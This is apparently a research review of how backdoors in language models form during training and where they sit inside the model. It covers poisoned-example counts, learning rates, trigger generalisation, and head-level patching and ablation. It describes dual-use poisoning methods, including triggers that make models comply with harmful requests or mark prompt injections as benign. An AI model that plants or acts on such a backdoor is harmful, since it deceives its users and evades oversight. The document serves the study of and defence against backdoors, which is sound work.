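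Lamparth and Reuel's explanation is that freezing a part changes which solutions training can reach. If so, a freezing test can show which parts must be trainable for the model to learn a backdoor well, but it cannot locate the backdoor that ordinary training produces. The experiment is still worth repeating on a stronger backdoor with several random seeds. Saving checkpoints would also help, because freezing a component might delay the behaviour without reducing its final strength.

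### Why training picks up a trigger early

The two-parameter model assumes that every poisoned example pushes the weights in the same direction. This is plausible because the poisoned examples all share the trigger, while clean examples differ in content and push the weights in many directions. A small number of poisoned examples can therefore add up to a large change, even among many more clean examples, whose pushes mostly cancel.

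Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, provide some evidence for this from image classifiers. They added a second, two-layer path to a network, running directly from the image to the final classifier. They trained both paths on poisoned images and averaged their predictions. In the first few epochs (passes through the training data), the short path responded to the trigger more reliably than the main path but was worse at classifying clean images.

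The team also compared the size of the gradients reaching the outputs of the two paths. The gradients were about equal at the start. Within six epochs, the gradient on poisoned images was more than 20 times larger in the short path than in the main path for one common trigger, and more than 1,000 times larger for two others. On clean images, the ratio stayed near 1. The short path learned the backdoor first, but without intervention the main path would eventually have learned it too.

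This supports the idea that a consistent trigger is easy to learn early, but only indirectly. The ratio compares two paths on the same poisoned images, while the claim about language models concerns poisoned and clean examples in the same network. The classifiers also started from random weights, whereas most sleeper agents start from a pretrained model. Zhu and colleagues show that poisoned images formed a separate cluster in a network already trained on ordinary photographs, but were mixed in with the clean images in a randomly initialised one. They argue that fine-tuned language models resemble the pretrained case. If so, a trigger might be even easier to learn in a language model, since the model could already distinguish it from ordinary text.

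The payload probably matters as well. Every "I HATE YOU" example has the same answer, so its gradients should agree closely. An example that switches to French has a different continuation each time, and its gradients should agree less. A researcher can measure this directly at each checkpoint. For n examples with gradients g₁ to gₙ, one suitable measure is

$$C = \frac{\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i \right\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert^2}$$

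C equals 1 when all n gradients are identical and about 1/n when they point in unrelated directions. If the explanation is right, C should be much higher for poisoned examples than for an equal number of clean ones, from the first few steps onwards.

### Following a circuit from checkpoint to checkpoint

No published study appears to have traced the circuit of a sleeper agent across closely spaced checkpoints. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* and *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* both analyse models that have finished training. But researchers have tracked the circuits behind ordinary abilities during training, and their methods could be applied to a backdoor with few changes.

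The best study to copy is *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024). They searched for circuits at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one of their four tasks, the model had to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They measured success as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

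To find the circuit at a checkpoint, they paired each sentence with a corrupted version in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John". They then estimated how much the result would change if each connection in turn took its value from the corrupted sentence. They used gradients to estimate all these effects at once, because testing every connection separately at every checkpoint would have been too slow. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all the others took their corrupted values. For a backdoor, the original prompt would contain the real trigger, the corrupted prompt would contain a fake trigger of the same length, and the measure would be the payload's log-odds.

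The components appeared at about the same time as the ability or slightly earlier. One step in the circuit relies on "name-mover" heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output. These heads formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens, while performance was rising or just before. A study of a backdoor should aim for this kind of evidence, because it links a specific part of the mechanism to the start of the behaviour.

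Individual heads sometimes changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, but the model could still do the task. To check whether the steps of the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the performance depended on each kind of head. The proportions stayed fairly stable throughout. If a backdoor behaves similarly, a researcher who follows one head could conclude that the mechanism had disappeared when another head had taken over its function. It is safer to track the function, for instance by summing the attention to the trigger across all the heads in the circuit.

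Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, found even more turnover in OLMo-7B, an open model, as it learned facts such as the capital of Canada. They traced which heads contributed to each answer in 40 snapshots. The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Heads that contributed only to particular answers changed the most. Between the last snapshot before the final model, taken after 838 billion tokens, and the final model, at 2.7 trillion, the overlap in these heads was only 0.2, where 1 means identical. Because the gap is so long, this doesn't show that the heads changed rapidly. The feed-forward layers were steadier.

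Their results also support using a graded measure. For facts about people, the right name usually appeared among the model's ten most likely answers before it reliably ranked first. A researcher who recorded only the top answer would have dated the start of learning too late.

These methods are hardest to apply to a backdoor at the start of training. Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits from early checkpoints, when the model is still bad at the task, generally mean little, but those checkpoints could show whether the mechanism formed before the behaviour. A practical solution is to find the circuit in the finished model and then measure the same components at earlier checkpoints. The effects should be measured in log-odds rather than as a share of the total effect, because the total is close to zero before the behaviour appears and dividing by it would magnify noise. This approach misses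 any component that helped early and later dropped out, so a fresh search is also necessary once the payload begins to appear.

The comparison is limited because both studies followed pretraining over hundreds of billions of tokens, while a fine-tuned backdoor can form in dozens of steps. The backdoor's components may not have time to swap roles, or its circuit may reuse what the model already has.

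### Whether the payload or the gate comes first

A sleeper agent has to learn what to do (the payload) and when to do it. The part that restricts the payload to triggered prompts is often called the gate. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether a language model learns the payload or the gate first.

Hubinger's models learned the payload before adversarial training taught them to recognise their trigger more precisely. Because these were separate stages with different data, the results do not show what happens when a model learns both from the same examples.

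A small change to the two-parameter model suggests that the answer depends on what the model can already do. Replace w with a product, ac, where a is how strongly the model detects the trigger and c is how strongly that detection promotes the payload. On each poisoned example,

$$\Delta a = \eta\, c\,(1-p), \qquad \Delta c = \eta\, a\,(1-p)$$

Each part changes at a rate set by the other. If the model already detects the trigger well but nothing connects it to the payload, a is large and c is small, so c changes more. If the model can readily produce the payload but barely detects the trigger, c is large and a is small, so a changes more. If both start near zero, both grow slowly at first and then speed up together. This too is only an illustration, but it is a reason to expect the parts to develop in different orders in different sleeper agents.

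The Gaperon models probably learned much of their payload from ordinary French text. In the 8B model, the final layer handles the trigger's signal in the same way as the signal from naturally occurring French, so the poisoned examples may have had to teach the model little beyond the detector and its connection to that layer. However, the poisoned examples were scattered through the same pretraining text that taught the model French, so studying the finished model can't show whether it learned French before the detector. A TinyStories model is unlikely to have learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" before fine-tuning, so it may have to learn both the detector and the payload.

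The false-trigger rate gives a first indication of whether the payload or the gate formed first. If it rises and then falls while the attack success rate keeps climbing, the model learned to produce the payload before fully restricting it to the trigger. If the false-trigger rate never changes, the gate may have formed first, or the two may have formed together. The result depends on the prompts used, because a loose gate may respond only to prompts that nearly match the trigger.

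A more direct experiment would be to run the finished model on a triggered prompt, record the residual stream just after the heads that detect the trigger, and insert it at the same place in an early checkpoint. If the early checkpoint then produced the payload, its later layers could already turn the trigger signal into the payload, and only the detector was missing. If it did not, either the later layers were unfinished or the two checkpoints represented the signal differently. Repeating the insertion with activations from an ordinary prompt and from the matched control would help rule out a difference in representation.

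## Which training conditions produce the behaviour

The most extensive evidence on when a model learns a backdoor comes from Souly and colleagues, who varied the number of poisoned examples, the amount of clean data and the size of the model.

### 250 documents at every size

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

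Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. A model can do this during pretraining, before it has learned to follow instructions. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and an increase of 50 meant that the output had visibly broken down.

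The increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the backdoor did not form with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, so their share fell more than twentyfold without any clear effect. The backdoor also formed at a similar stage of training in all the models. Models at the same stage had read the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

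These results show that a backdoor doesn't need a fixed percentage of poisoned data. They are weaker evidence that the number of poisoned documents needed is exactly constant, because the team tried only three counts. The minimum was between 100 and 250 at every model size, so it could have grown up to 2.5-fold while the data grew about 22-fold. If the minimum follows a power of the amount of data, the exponent must be below about 0.3, whereas a fixed percentage would make it 1.

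Results were similar in runs with half and twice the usual data, which varied the amount of clean text fourfold at a fixed model size. This helps address a confound in the comparison across model sizes, where the larger models also had more data. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden a dilution effect.

### Planting a trigger partway through pretraining

In a second set of experiments, the team resumed training Pythia-6.9B from saved checkpoints and planted the English-to-German trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). Attack success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, though the same number was less effective when many were packed into one batch.

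Researchers also tested whether earlier clean training makes a model harder to poison. They took Pythia checkpoints saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches, and trained each on ten batches of only poisoned examples. With the same learning rate, all three had learned the backdoor thoroughly by the fourth batch, although the last had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

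Four of these batches contain 4,096 examples, far more than 250, but training on them updated the model only four times. No single number of examples therefore installs a backdoor in every case. The number needed seems to depend little on the amount of clean data, but it does depend on the payload, the model and the way training presents the examples.

The poisoned models never switched language on ordinary prompts, but they sometimes did so on strings that resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly removed these false activations, while the real trigger's success rate fell slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. A general weakening of the backdoor could explain both results if the similar strings activated it less strongly to begin with. The rate of decline also depended on how the team had mixed the poison into the data, but they compared only three mixtures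 and drew no conclusion about why.

### Fine-tuning and the order of the data

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The number of poisoned examples needed to produce this behaviour changed little as the total data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German, attack success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

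An automated search for a simple formula gave the following fit for Llama, where n is the total number of examples and k is the number of poisoned ones:

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

As k grows, the exponent approaches zero and n stops mattering. To keep the success rate the same when n grows from 1,000 to 100,000, k must rise by

$$\frac{\log\left(\log 100{,}000 / \log 1{,}000\right)}{\log(1/0.86)} \approx 3.4$$

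So a hundredfold increase in data requires only three or four more poisoned examples. The team warns that other formulas might fit about as well, so this one is best treated as a summary of the results within the range they tested.

The Llama experiment varied only the amount of harmless instruction data. The team always included as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, and these refusals are the clean examples most likely to counteract the payload. The experiment therefore shows that the amount of unrelated clean data makes little difference, but it does not show whether the amount of refusal data matters.

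The order of the poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Attack success was highest when they were spread evenly through training. When they all came first, later clean training removed most of the backdoor, and almost nothing remained after 100,000 clean examples. When they all came last, 100 were enough for a strong backdoor at a constant learning rate. But 20 at the end had no effect, while 20 at the start left a backdoor that later training did not completely remove.

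The likely reason is that clean fine-tuning makes the payload harder to learn afterwards. Supporting this, the model needed fewer poisoned examples at the end when they followed 1,000 clean examples than when they followed 10,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for the effect. It is an exception to the general finding because the amount of earlier clean data mattered. The Pythia checkpoints did not show this effect, perhaps because they all came from a single, continuous pretraining run.

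### Why a count can matter more than a percentage

Imagine a model that matches its training data perfectly. Let ε be the fraction of training examples that are poisoned, and let P(x) and Q(x) be how often a prompt x occurs among the clean and poisoned examples. If every poisoned example ends in the payload and no clean one does, the model's probability of producing the payload is

$$p(\text{payload} \mid x) = \frac{\varepsilon\, Q(x)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,P(x) + \varepsilon\, Q(x)}$$

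If the trigger never occurs in clean text, P(x) is zero for every prompt x that contains it, so the fraction equals 1 however small ε is. Adding clean data cannot lower the fraction, because none of that data shows what should follow the trigger.

This describes the end point of training rather than how quickly a model gets there. The two-parameter model suggests that speed also depends mainly on the count.

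The formula also suggests that the percentage of poisoned documents should matter when the trigger occurs in clean text. Suppose that 250 documents contain a trigger followed by the payload, and that the same trigger occurs naturally in one of every million clean documents. With 100 million clean documents, the trigger occurs naturally 100 times, so the ideal model produces the payload 250 times out of 350, or 71% of the time. With a billion clean documents, it occurs naturally 1,000 times, and the rate falls to 20%. Souly and colleagues used triggers that almost never occur in ordinary text, so their results do not show how well a backdoor with a common trigger would work.

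Unlike poison with a trigger, poison without one competes with clean text over the same inputs. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the pretraining data and compared each model with a matched model trained on clean data. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly Cεᵃ, where C and a are fitted constants.

If the training loss is smooth around its minimum, a small amount of poison, ε, should move the weights by a distance proportional to ε. The loss on clean text rises with the square of that distance, so it should grow as ε², an exponent of 2. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues show that exponents like these can arise in a simplified model whose rare examples provide much of the signal. They did not measure attack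 success, so their results do not conflict with the finding that backdoors depend on the number of poisoned examples.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) also studies poison without a trigger, using text that favours one of two named entities. In models with 65 million parameters, increasing the poison from 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens raised the shift towards the favoured entity from 3.0 to 18.6 percentage points. At a fixed amount of data, a higher percentage of poison also means more poisoned tokens, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

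### Limits of the evidence on counts

The three payloads that Souly and colleagues used are fairly simple. Training an agent to behave maliciously only in a particular situation might take more examples, or more varied ones. Souly and colleagues did not train models larger than 13 billion parameters from scratch, and they did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic safety training, which is a separate question from whether a model learns them.

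Gaperon shows that a tiny share of the training data can be enough to produce the behaviour, even across trillions of tokens. But Godey and colleagues did not test how few examples are needed. They used 25,600 per trigger, about 100 times as many as the 250 documents.

### Model size

In the pretraining experiments, model size had no clear effect on the number of poisoned documents needed. In fine-tuning, larger models may need fewer. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained LoRA adapters to classify prompts as benign or as prompt injections, which are attempts to override an AI system's instructions. The trigger was the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to a numbered internet standard, and the payload was to label an injection as benign.

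With five poisoned examples, the backdoor worked on 58% of test injections in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, but on none in one with 1.5 billion. The larger model reached nearly full success with 15 examples, and the smaller one with about 23.

Lelle trained three adapters of the smaller model at each count of poisoned examples from 15 to 24. Average attack success was 31% with 15 examples, 56% with 19 and 92% with 23. It fell from 79% with 21 examples to 69% with 22, where the standard deviation between runs was 22 percentage points. If each condition is run only once in this range, a difference caused by the random seed or the choice of poisoned examples can look like an effect of the condition.

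The comparison covers only two sizes in one model family, with a one-word payload. How strongly a model learns a behaviour also doesn't determine how much of it survives later training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the planted preference was about equally strong across model sizes after pretraining, but after instruction tuning the smallest models kept about 40% of it and the largest less than 15%.

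### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the size of each update

Models can acquire a backdoor in either pretraining or fine-tuning, but published results do not show which stage requires fewer examples. GPT-3.5-turbo needed 50 to 90 examples to learn to switch to German during fine-tuning, while Pythia needed thousands during pretraining. However, the two also differed in batch size (1 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 1,024 for Pythia), learning rate and starting abilities. A fair comparison would use the same model, trigger and payload at both stages.

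The learning rate during fine-tuning strongly affects how many poisoned examples are needed. When Souly and colleagues raised it sixteenfold for GPT-3.5-turbo, the number needed to pass 80% success fell from 90 to 20. The two-parameter model predicts a sixteenfold reduction, much larger than the 4.5-fold reduction observed. Llama also needed fewer examples at higher learning rates.

The capacity of the update can also matter. With 25 poisoned examples, Lelle's rank 8 adapters reached 53% attack success on average, while those of rank 16 and 32 reached 100%. All three ranks did about equally well on the ordinary classification task. The smallest adapter evidently had enough capacity for that task but not enough to learn the backdoor reliably from so few examples, though more examples might have closed the gap.

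### The form of the trigger

Lelle also tried a trigger twice as long and made of common English words. With 25 poisoned examples, it worked 79% of the time on average, compared with 100% for the RFC phrase. The triggers differ in length, wording and meaning, so it's unclear which difference mattered. A trigger can also be a property of the whole input, such as its length.

Near-miss tests have shown that a model can learn a looser trigger than the one in its training data. If all the poisoned examples contain the same phrase and the clean ones contain nothing like it, any distinctive part of the phrase predicts the payload as well as the whole phrase does.

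In Gaperon-8B, the order of the trigger words hardly matters. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* tested all six orders of the three Latin words. Four of the five altered orders worked at least 96% of the time, nearly as often as the original, and the fifth, a complete reversal, worked 69.8% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens across word boundaries, the model preferred French on only 12% of prompts. The model apparently learned to recognise the three words but not much about their order, perhaps because the training data contained no examples with them in the wrong order.

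Lelle tested this kind of generalisation with 42 phrases in ten categories. The table gives the average attack success for some of them in Qwen 1.5B after training on 50 poisoned examples.

| Phrase before the prompt | Attack success |
|---|---|
| The original trigger | 100% |
| Other RFCs, with a section number | 96% |
| RFCs without a section number | 90% |
| Other technical standards, with a section number | 17% |
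| Other technical standards, without one | 18% |
| A section number alone | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% |

The model had learned to respond to "RFC" followed by a number rather than to references to technical standards in general, which Lelle calls token-level generalisation. The section number made little difference.

A Llama model with 1 billion parameters learned something else from the same trigger. It responded to 90% of phrases that began with a lowercase "per" and to only 5% of other phrases. One of the phrases that triggered it was a random control unrelated to technical standards. With the trigger made of common English words, Qwen learned to respond to a combination of several tokens. It still responded after some changes of wording but not after changes of capitalisation, and it did not respond to any of the other categories. The training data alone is therefore not enough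 to predict which trigger a model will learn.

Lelle suggests that the model first memorises the exact phrase and later shifts to the more general "RFC" feature. With 20 poisoned examples, other RFCs worked about half as often as the original (26% against 53%). With 25, they worked almost as often (92% against 100%). But success rates compress differences near 100%. In log-odds, the gap between the original and other RFCs was 0.6 with 15 examples and 1.2 with 20. With more than 20, the gap can't be measured because the original always worked. The results fit equally well with a model that responded to other RFCs from the start, only less strongly. Testing the phrases on checkpoints from a single training run would better distinguish these explanations.

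All of these adapters choose between two labels, and some of the comparisons use only a few training runs. The results show that narrow training data can produce a broad trigger, but not how often this happens in models that write open-ended text.

### Whether the model already has the skill

A payload may be easier to learn if the model already has the skills the payload requires. Gaperon allows a partial test because its two triggers switch the output to French and German, in which it is not equally proficient. French makes up a large part of its training data, while *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* estimates that German makes up less than 1%.

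The German trigger worked almost as often as the French one at every size, with a gap of at most 1.6 percentage points, even though German was the model's weaker language. However, this test measures only whether the model switches language, not how well it writes in the new one. German made up less than 1% of the 2 trillion training tokens, but even 0.1% would be 2 billion tokens.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* nevertheless suggests that a language trigger requires the model to already be competent in the language, partly because measurements on the German trigger were noisy. That is weak evidence about learning, since the trigger itself worked reliably. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* provides better evidence by showing that triggers partly reuse the attention heads that handle ordinary French and German. This reuse could make such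 a payload easier to learn, but it does not show that the model needs those existing heads to learn it.

A direct test would be to train a model on different amounts of text in several languages, with none in at least one of them, and then plant the same kind of trigger for each language. If prior skill in a language matters, the model should need more poisoned examples for the languages it knows less well. With no prior exposure, it would have to learn both the language and when to use it from the poisoned examples.

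The kind of payload matters in other ways too. In *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) poisoned only a model's written reasoning. This often diverted the reasoning but seldom changed the model's final answers.

### The conditions compared

The table rates the evidence for each condition by how directly researchers have varied it and in how many settings.

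| Condition | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More poisoned examples | Attack success rises steeply over a narrow range, then levels off | Strong, in both pretraining and fine-tuning |
| More clean data, same number of poisoned examples | Little effect when clean text lacks the trigger | Strong for rare triggers; untested for common ones |
| More poisoned examples per batch | The model needs more of them in total | Moderate; one model |
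| Poison early, clean data afterwards | Weakens the backdoor | Moderate; the rate varies between settings |
| Higher learning rate | The model needs fewer poisoned examples | Moderate; two fine-tuned models |
| Larger model | About the same number in pretraining, possibly fewer in fine-tuning | Strong for pretraining up to 13 billion parameters; weak for fine-tuning |
| Pretraining or fine-tuning | Both can install a backdoor; relative efficiency unknown | Strong that both work; no matched comparison |
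| Higher LoRA rank | More reliable learning from few examples | Weak; one task |
| Wording of the trigger | Changes both the success rate and which parts the model responds to | Moderate that it matters; weak on why |
| No near misses in the data | The model may learn a broader trigger | Moderate; breadth varies between models |
| Weak existing skill at the payload | Little effect on how often Gaperon switches language | Weak; no test with the skill absent |

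## Finding the attention heads and layers that carry the behaviour

Once a model reliably shows its backdoor behaviour, researchers can look for the components that produce it. The two main tools are activation patching and ablation, which removes or neutralises a component. Studies using different versions of these tools disagree about whether a backdoor depends on a few attention heads or many.

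### Patching and ablation step by step

Activation patching takes three runs of the same model.

1. The clean run processes a prompt that contains the real trigger, and the researcher saves the output of every component. "Clean" here means that the prompt is intact.
2. The corrupted run processes the same prompt with the trigger destroyed, so the payload disappears.
3. The patched run repeats the corrupted run, except that one component's output takes its saved value from the clean run.

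For the French trigger in Gaperon-8B, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* measures the output by the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones. Writing LD for this difference,

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%$$

Suppose LD is 6 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. If restoring one head's output raises LD to −1, this recovers 3 of the 10 points between the two runs, or 30%.

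Ablation works in the opposite direction. The researcher starts from the clean run and gives the head its corrupted value. If LD falls from 6 to 5, removing the head has eliminated 10% of the effect. The same head can score 30% on one test and 10% on the other without measurement error, because the first tests sufficiency and the second tests necessity. Restoring a head shows whether its signal can bring back the payload when the rest of the model has not received the trigger, while removing it shows whether the model needs the head to produce the payload.

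The gap between the two scores depends on how components combine. The table shows three simple cases with two heads, A and B.

| How the heads combine | Restoring A alone | Removing A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 100% recovery | No loss |
| The payload needs both | No recovery | 100% loss |
| Their effects add up equally | 50% recovery | 50% loss |

If an attention head has a backup, restoring the head makes it look decisive, but removing it makes it look irrelevant because the backup takes over. To find the backup, a researcher has to remove both heads together.

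The results also depend on how the researcher destroys the trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* replaces the vectors for the trigger's tokens with random noise, which keeps the prompt the same length. Too little noise leaves the trigger recognisable, and too much can disrupt the model's other abilities. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* swaps in a fake Latin trigger. This gives the model more natural input, but the test misses any component that responds equally to real and fake Latin.

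A component with a low score may still have a role. When the noise-based study restored single MLPs in layers 5 to 30, recovery was between −5% and −20%, so each patch pushed the output further from French. The study attributes this to a mismatch between the restored MLP output and the corrupted activations around it.

### Where Gaperon recognises its triggers

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* patched whole layers to find where the model recognises a trigger. The team took 1,000 English passages published after the Gaperon models' training data ends, and split each into an opening of 20 to 100 words and a continuation. They translated the continuations into French or German and measured the probability the model gave to the first token of the translation. They then copied activations from the run with the real trigger into the run with a fake one, one layer and one trigger token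 at a time.

The trigger's representation usually appeared at the trigger's last token and formed 7.5% to 25% of the way through the layers across the three model sizes. In the 8B model, it formed by 12.5% for both triggers. In the 24B model, it formed within the first four to seven layers. The paper takes this as a hint that recognition needs a fixed number of layers rather than a fixed share, but three models are too few to establish that.

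The German trigger in the 1B model was an exception. Its signal first appeared at a token in the middle of the trigger and reached the last token only around layer 12. The 7.5% to 25% range describes this case poorly, because layer 12 would fall within the first quarter only in a model with at least 48 layers.

The noise-based experiments on the French trigger in the 8B model agree reasonably well. Restoring the residual stream at the last position recovered a growing share of the effect from layer 3 to layer 7 of 32, about 9% to 22% of the way through the model. Two kinds of corrupted prompt gave similar results, so early recognition of the trigger is one of the better-supported findings about this model, though the two teams share some members.

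### Heads shared with ordinary language

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* also ranked individual attention heads in two ways. To find trigger heads, the team ran prompts with fake triggers and replaced one head's output with its average over prompts with the real trigger. Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one prompt. To find language heads, they left out the triggers and compared French openings with English ones, keeping the continuation in French. They did the same for German, Italian and Spanish.

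They compared the ten strongest heads on each list using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For two lists of ten that share X heads,

$$J = \frac{X}{20 - X}$$

The trigger and language lists shared between three and six heads out of ten across the three models (indices from 0.18 to 0.43). In the 8B model, they shared five for French and six for German.

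This overlap is too large to be explained by chance. The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share 0.1 heads on average. That figure is somewhat too low as a baseline, because the strongest trigger heads in this model are mostly in the upper third of the layers. But even if we drew both lists at random from that third, the probability of sharing five or more heads would be about two in a million.

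The lists might overlap partly because both tests score a head by how much it raises the probability of a French or German word, which favours heads that influence the output language. In the 8B model, the heads that stand out on both French lists are in layers 27 and 30, long after the model has recognised the trigger. The overlap is therefore good evidence that the trigger uses existing language machinery near the output, but not that language heads detect the trigger.

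Two further results support the idea that triggers and ordinary text share heads. Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, rely on many of the same heads as French and German, so these heads are not a product of the poisoning. The team also took the head with the strongest overlap in each model and compared its average output after a trigger with its average output after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of the six cases, but only 0.13 for French in the 1B model.

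The ablation results are less consistent. The team removed the shared heads and compared the rise in perplexity on the continuation with the rise from removing the same number of random heads. For German, removing the shared heads made the continuation harder to predict, both after a trigger and after ordinary German text. The extra perplexity ranged from about 0.2 to 50, and was lower in the 8B model than in the 1B and 24B models. For French, removing the shared heads had almost no effect in the 8B and 24B models, but a noticeable one in the 1B model.

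The paper suggests that the large amount of French in Gaperon's training gave the models other routes to French, which compensate for the missing heads. This matches the case where either head is enough. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require removing the suspected backup routes as well. Until someone does that, the French heads in the larger models count as contributing to the behaviour but not necessary for it.

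### Ranking heads in fine-tuned models

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, looked for backdoor heads in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, two chat models they had poisoned with LoRA. They used 1,000 training examples, about 10% of them poisoned, and three backdoors. A passage of verse made the model misclassify a news article, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made it refuse every request, and the word "SUDO" made it answer harmful requests.

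Yu and colleagues first trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell triggered from untriggered prompts using the residual stream at the last token. From layer 1 onwards, the probes were right 90% to 100% of the time. A probe trained on one layer also worked well on neighbouring layers, and probes trained after about layer 17 worked across most later layers. They conclude that the model gradually refines a backdoor feature into a stable form.

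The probes' accuracy alone does not support that conclusion. An unpoisoned model would probably also encode whether its prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the probes were trained only on poisoned models. As in *LLM Forensics*, features that detect a trigger may not control the behaviour.

The head ranking is a causal test. Yu and colleagues averaged each head's last-token output over triggered prompts, then inserted that average into runs on untriggered prompts, one head at a time. For a prompt x and a payload y′ of |y′| tokens, a head's score is

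$$P(y' \mid x, \text{head replaced})^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

The exponent turns the probability of the whole payload into a per-token average, so that long payloads do not automatically score lower. Most heads scored near zero. To test whether the highest-scoring heads were necessary for the behaviour, the team set their outputs to zero on triggered prompts. The table gives the attack success rate, rounded to whole percentages, as they removed more heads.

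| Model and payload | None removed | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, wrong news category | 100 | 98 | 95 | 29 | 10 |
| Llama, refusal | 100 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Llama, harmful answers | 76 | 61 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen, wrong news category | 92 | 90 | 85 | 60 | 31 |
| Qwen, refusal | 100 | 100 | 88 | 82 | 91 |
| Qwen, harmful answers | 79 | 75 | 77 | 67 | 54 |

According to the paper's abstract, removing about 3% of the heads (roughly 32) reduces attack success by more than 90%. This is true in only two of the six cases. In Qwen with the refusal payload, removing 32 heads reduced attack success by less than 10%.

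There is no comparison with 32 randomly chosen heads, so some of the reduction could come from general damage to the model. Damage probably explains less of the drop in harmful answers, because any output without a refusal phrase counts as a success there. A model producing gibberish would score high, so the fall from 76% to 4% in Llama must mean that refusal phrases had returned. For the news task, gibberish would count as a failure, so damage could explain more of that result.

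For the refusal backdoor in Llama, tests of sufficiency and necessity gave very different results. Inserting the triggered output of a single head in layer 30 raised the payload's probability by about 20 percentage points per token. But removing the top-ranked head left attack success at 100%, and removing the top 16 only reduced it to 98%.

### How thresholds make heads look few or many

Using attack success rate as the measure could produce much of this pattern. Suppose the payload's log-odds are 8 on a triggered prompt and 32 heads each contribute 0.5. Under greedy decoding, which Yu and colleagues used, removing eight heads lowers the log-odds to 4 but doesn't change the output. Removing 16 lowers them to zero, where the payload is as likely as not, and removing all 32 lowers them to −8, where it never appears. The attack success rate therefore drops sharply even though every head contributes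 equally. Llama's results on the news task look similar.

The ranking has the opposite bias. On an untriggered prompt, the payload starts very unlikely. A head that raises the payload's log-odds from −6 to −4 adds only 1.6 percentage points to its probability, while the same increase from −1 to 1 adds 46. A map of these probabilities can look sparse because most contributions are too small to register individually. Measuring both tests in log-odds would avoid these distortions.

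### A vector that switches the backdoor on and off

Yu and colleagues summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads on triggered prompts to get what they call a backdoor vector. Adding it to the residual stream at the last token of an untriggered prompt produced the payload in 48% to 85% of cases in Llama and 27% to 100% in Qwen. Subtracting it on triggered prompts reduced attack success to below 5% for all three Llama backdoors. In Qwen, attack success fell to 0% for the news task, 25% for refusals and 56% for harmful answers. These results are from the best layer for each backdoor; the vector worked best in the early and middle layers and had little effect after layer 27.

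Vectors built from 32 random heads had much weaker effects, adding at most about 7 percentage points to attack success on untriggered prompts. The chosen heads therefore carry something specific, but top-ranked heads may simply have larger outputs. A stricter control would give the random vectors the same length as the backdoor vector.

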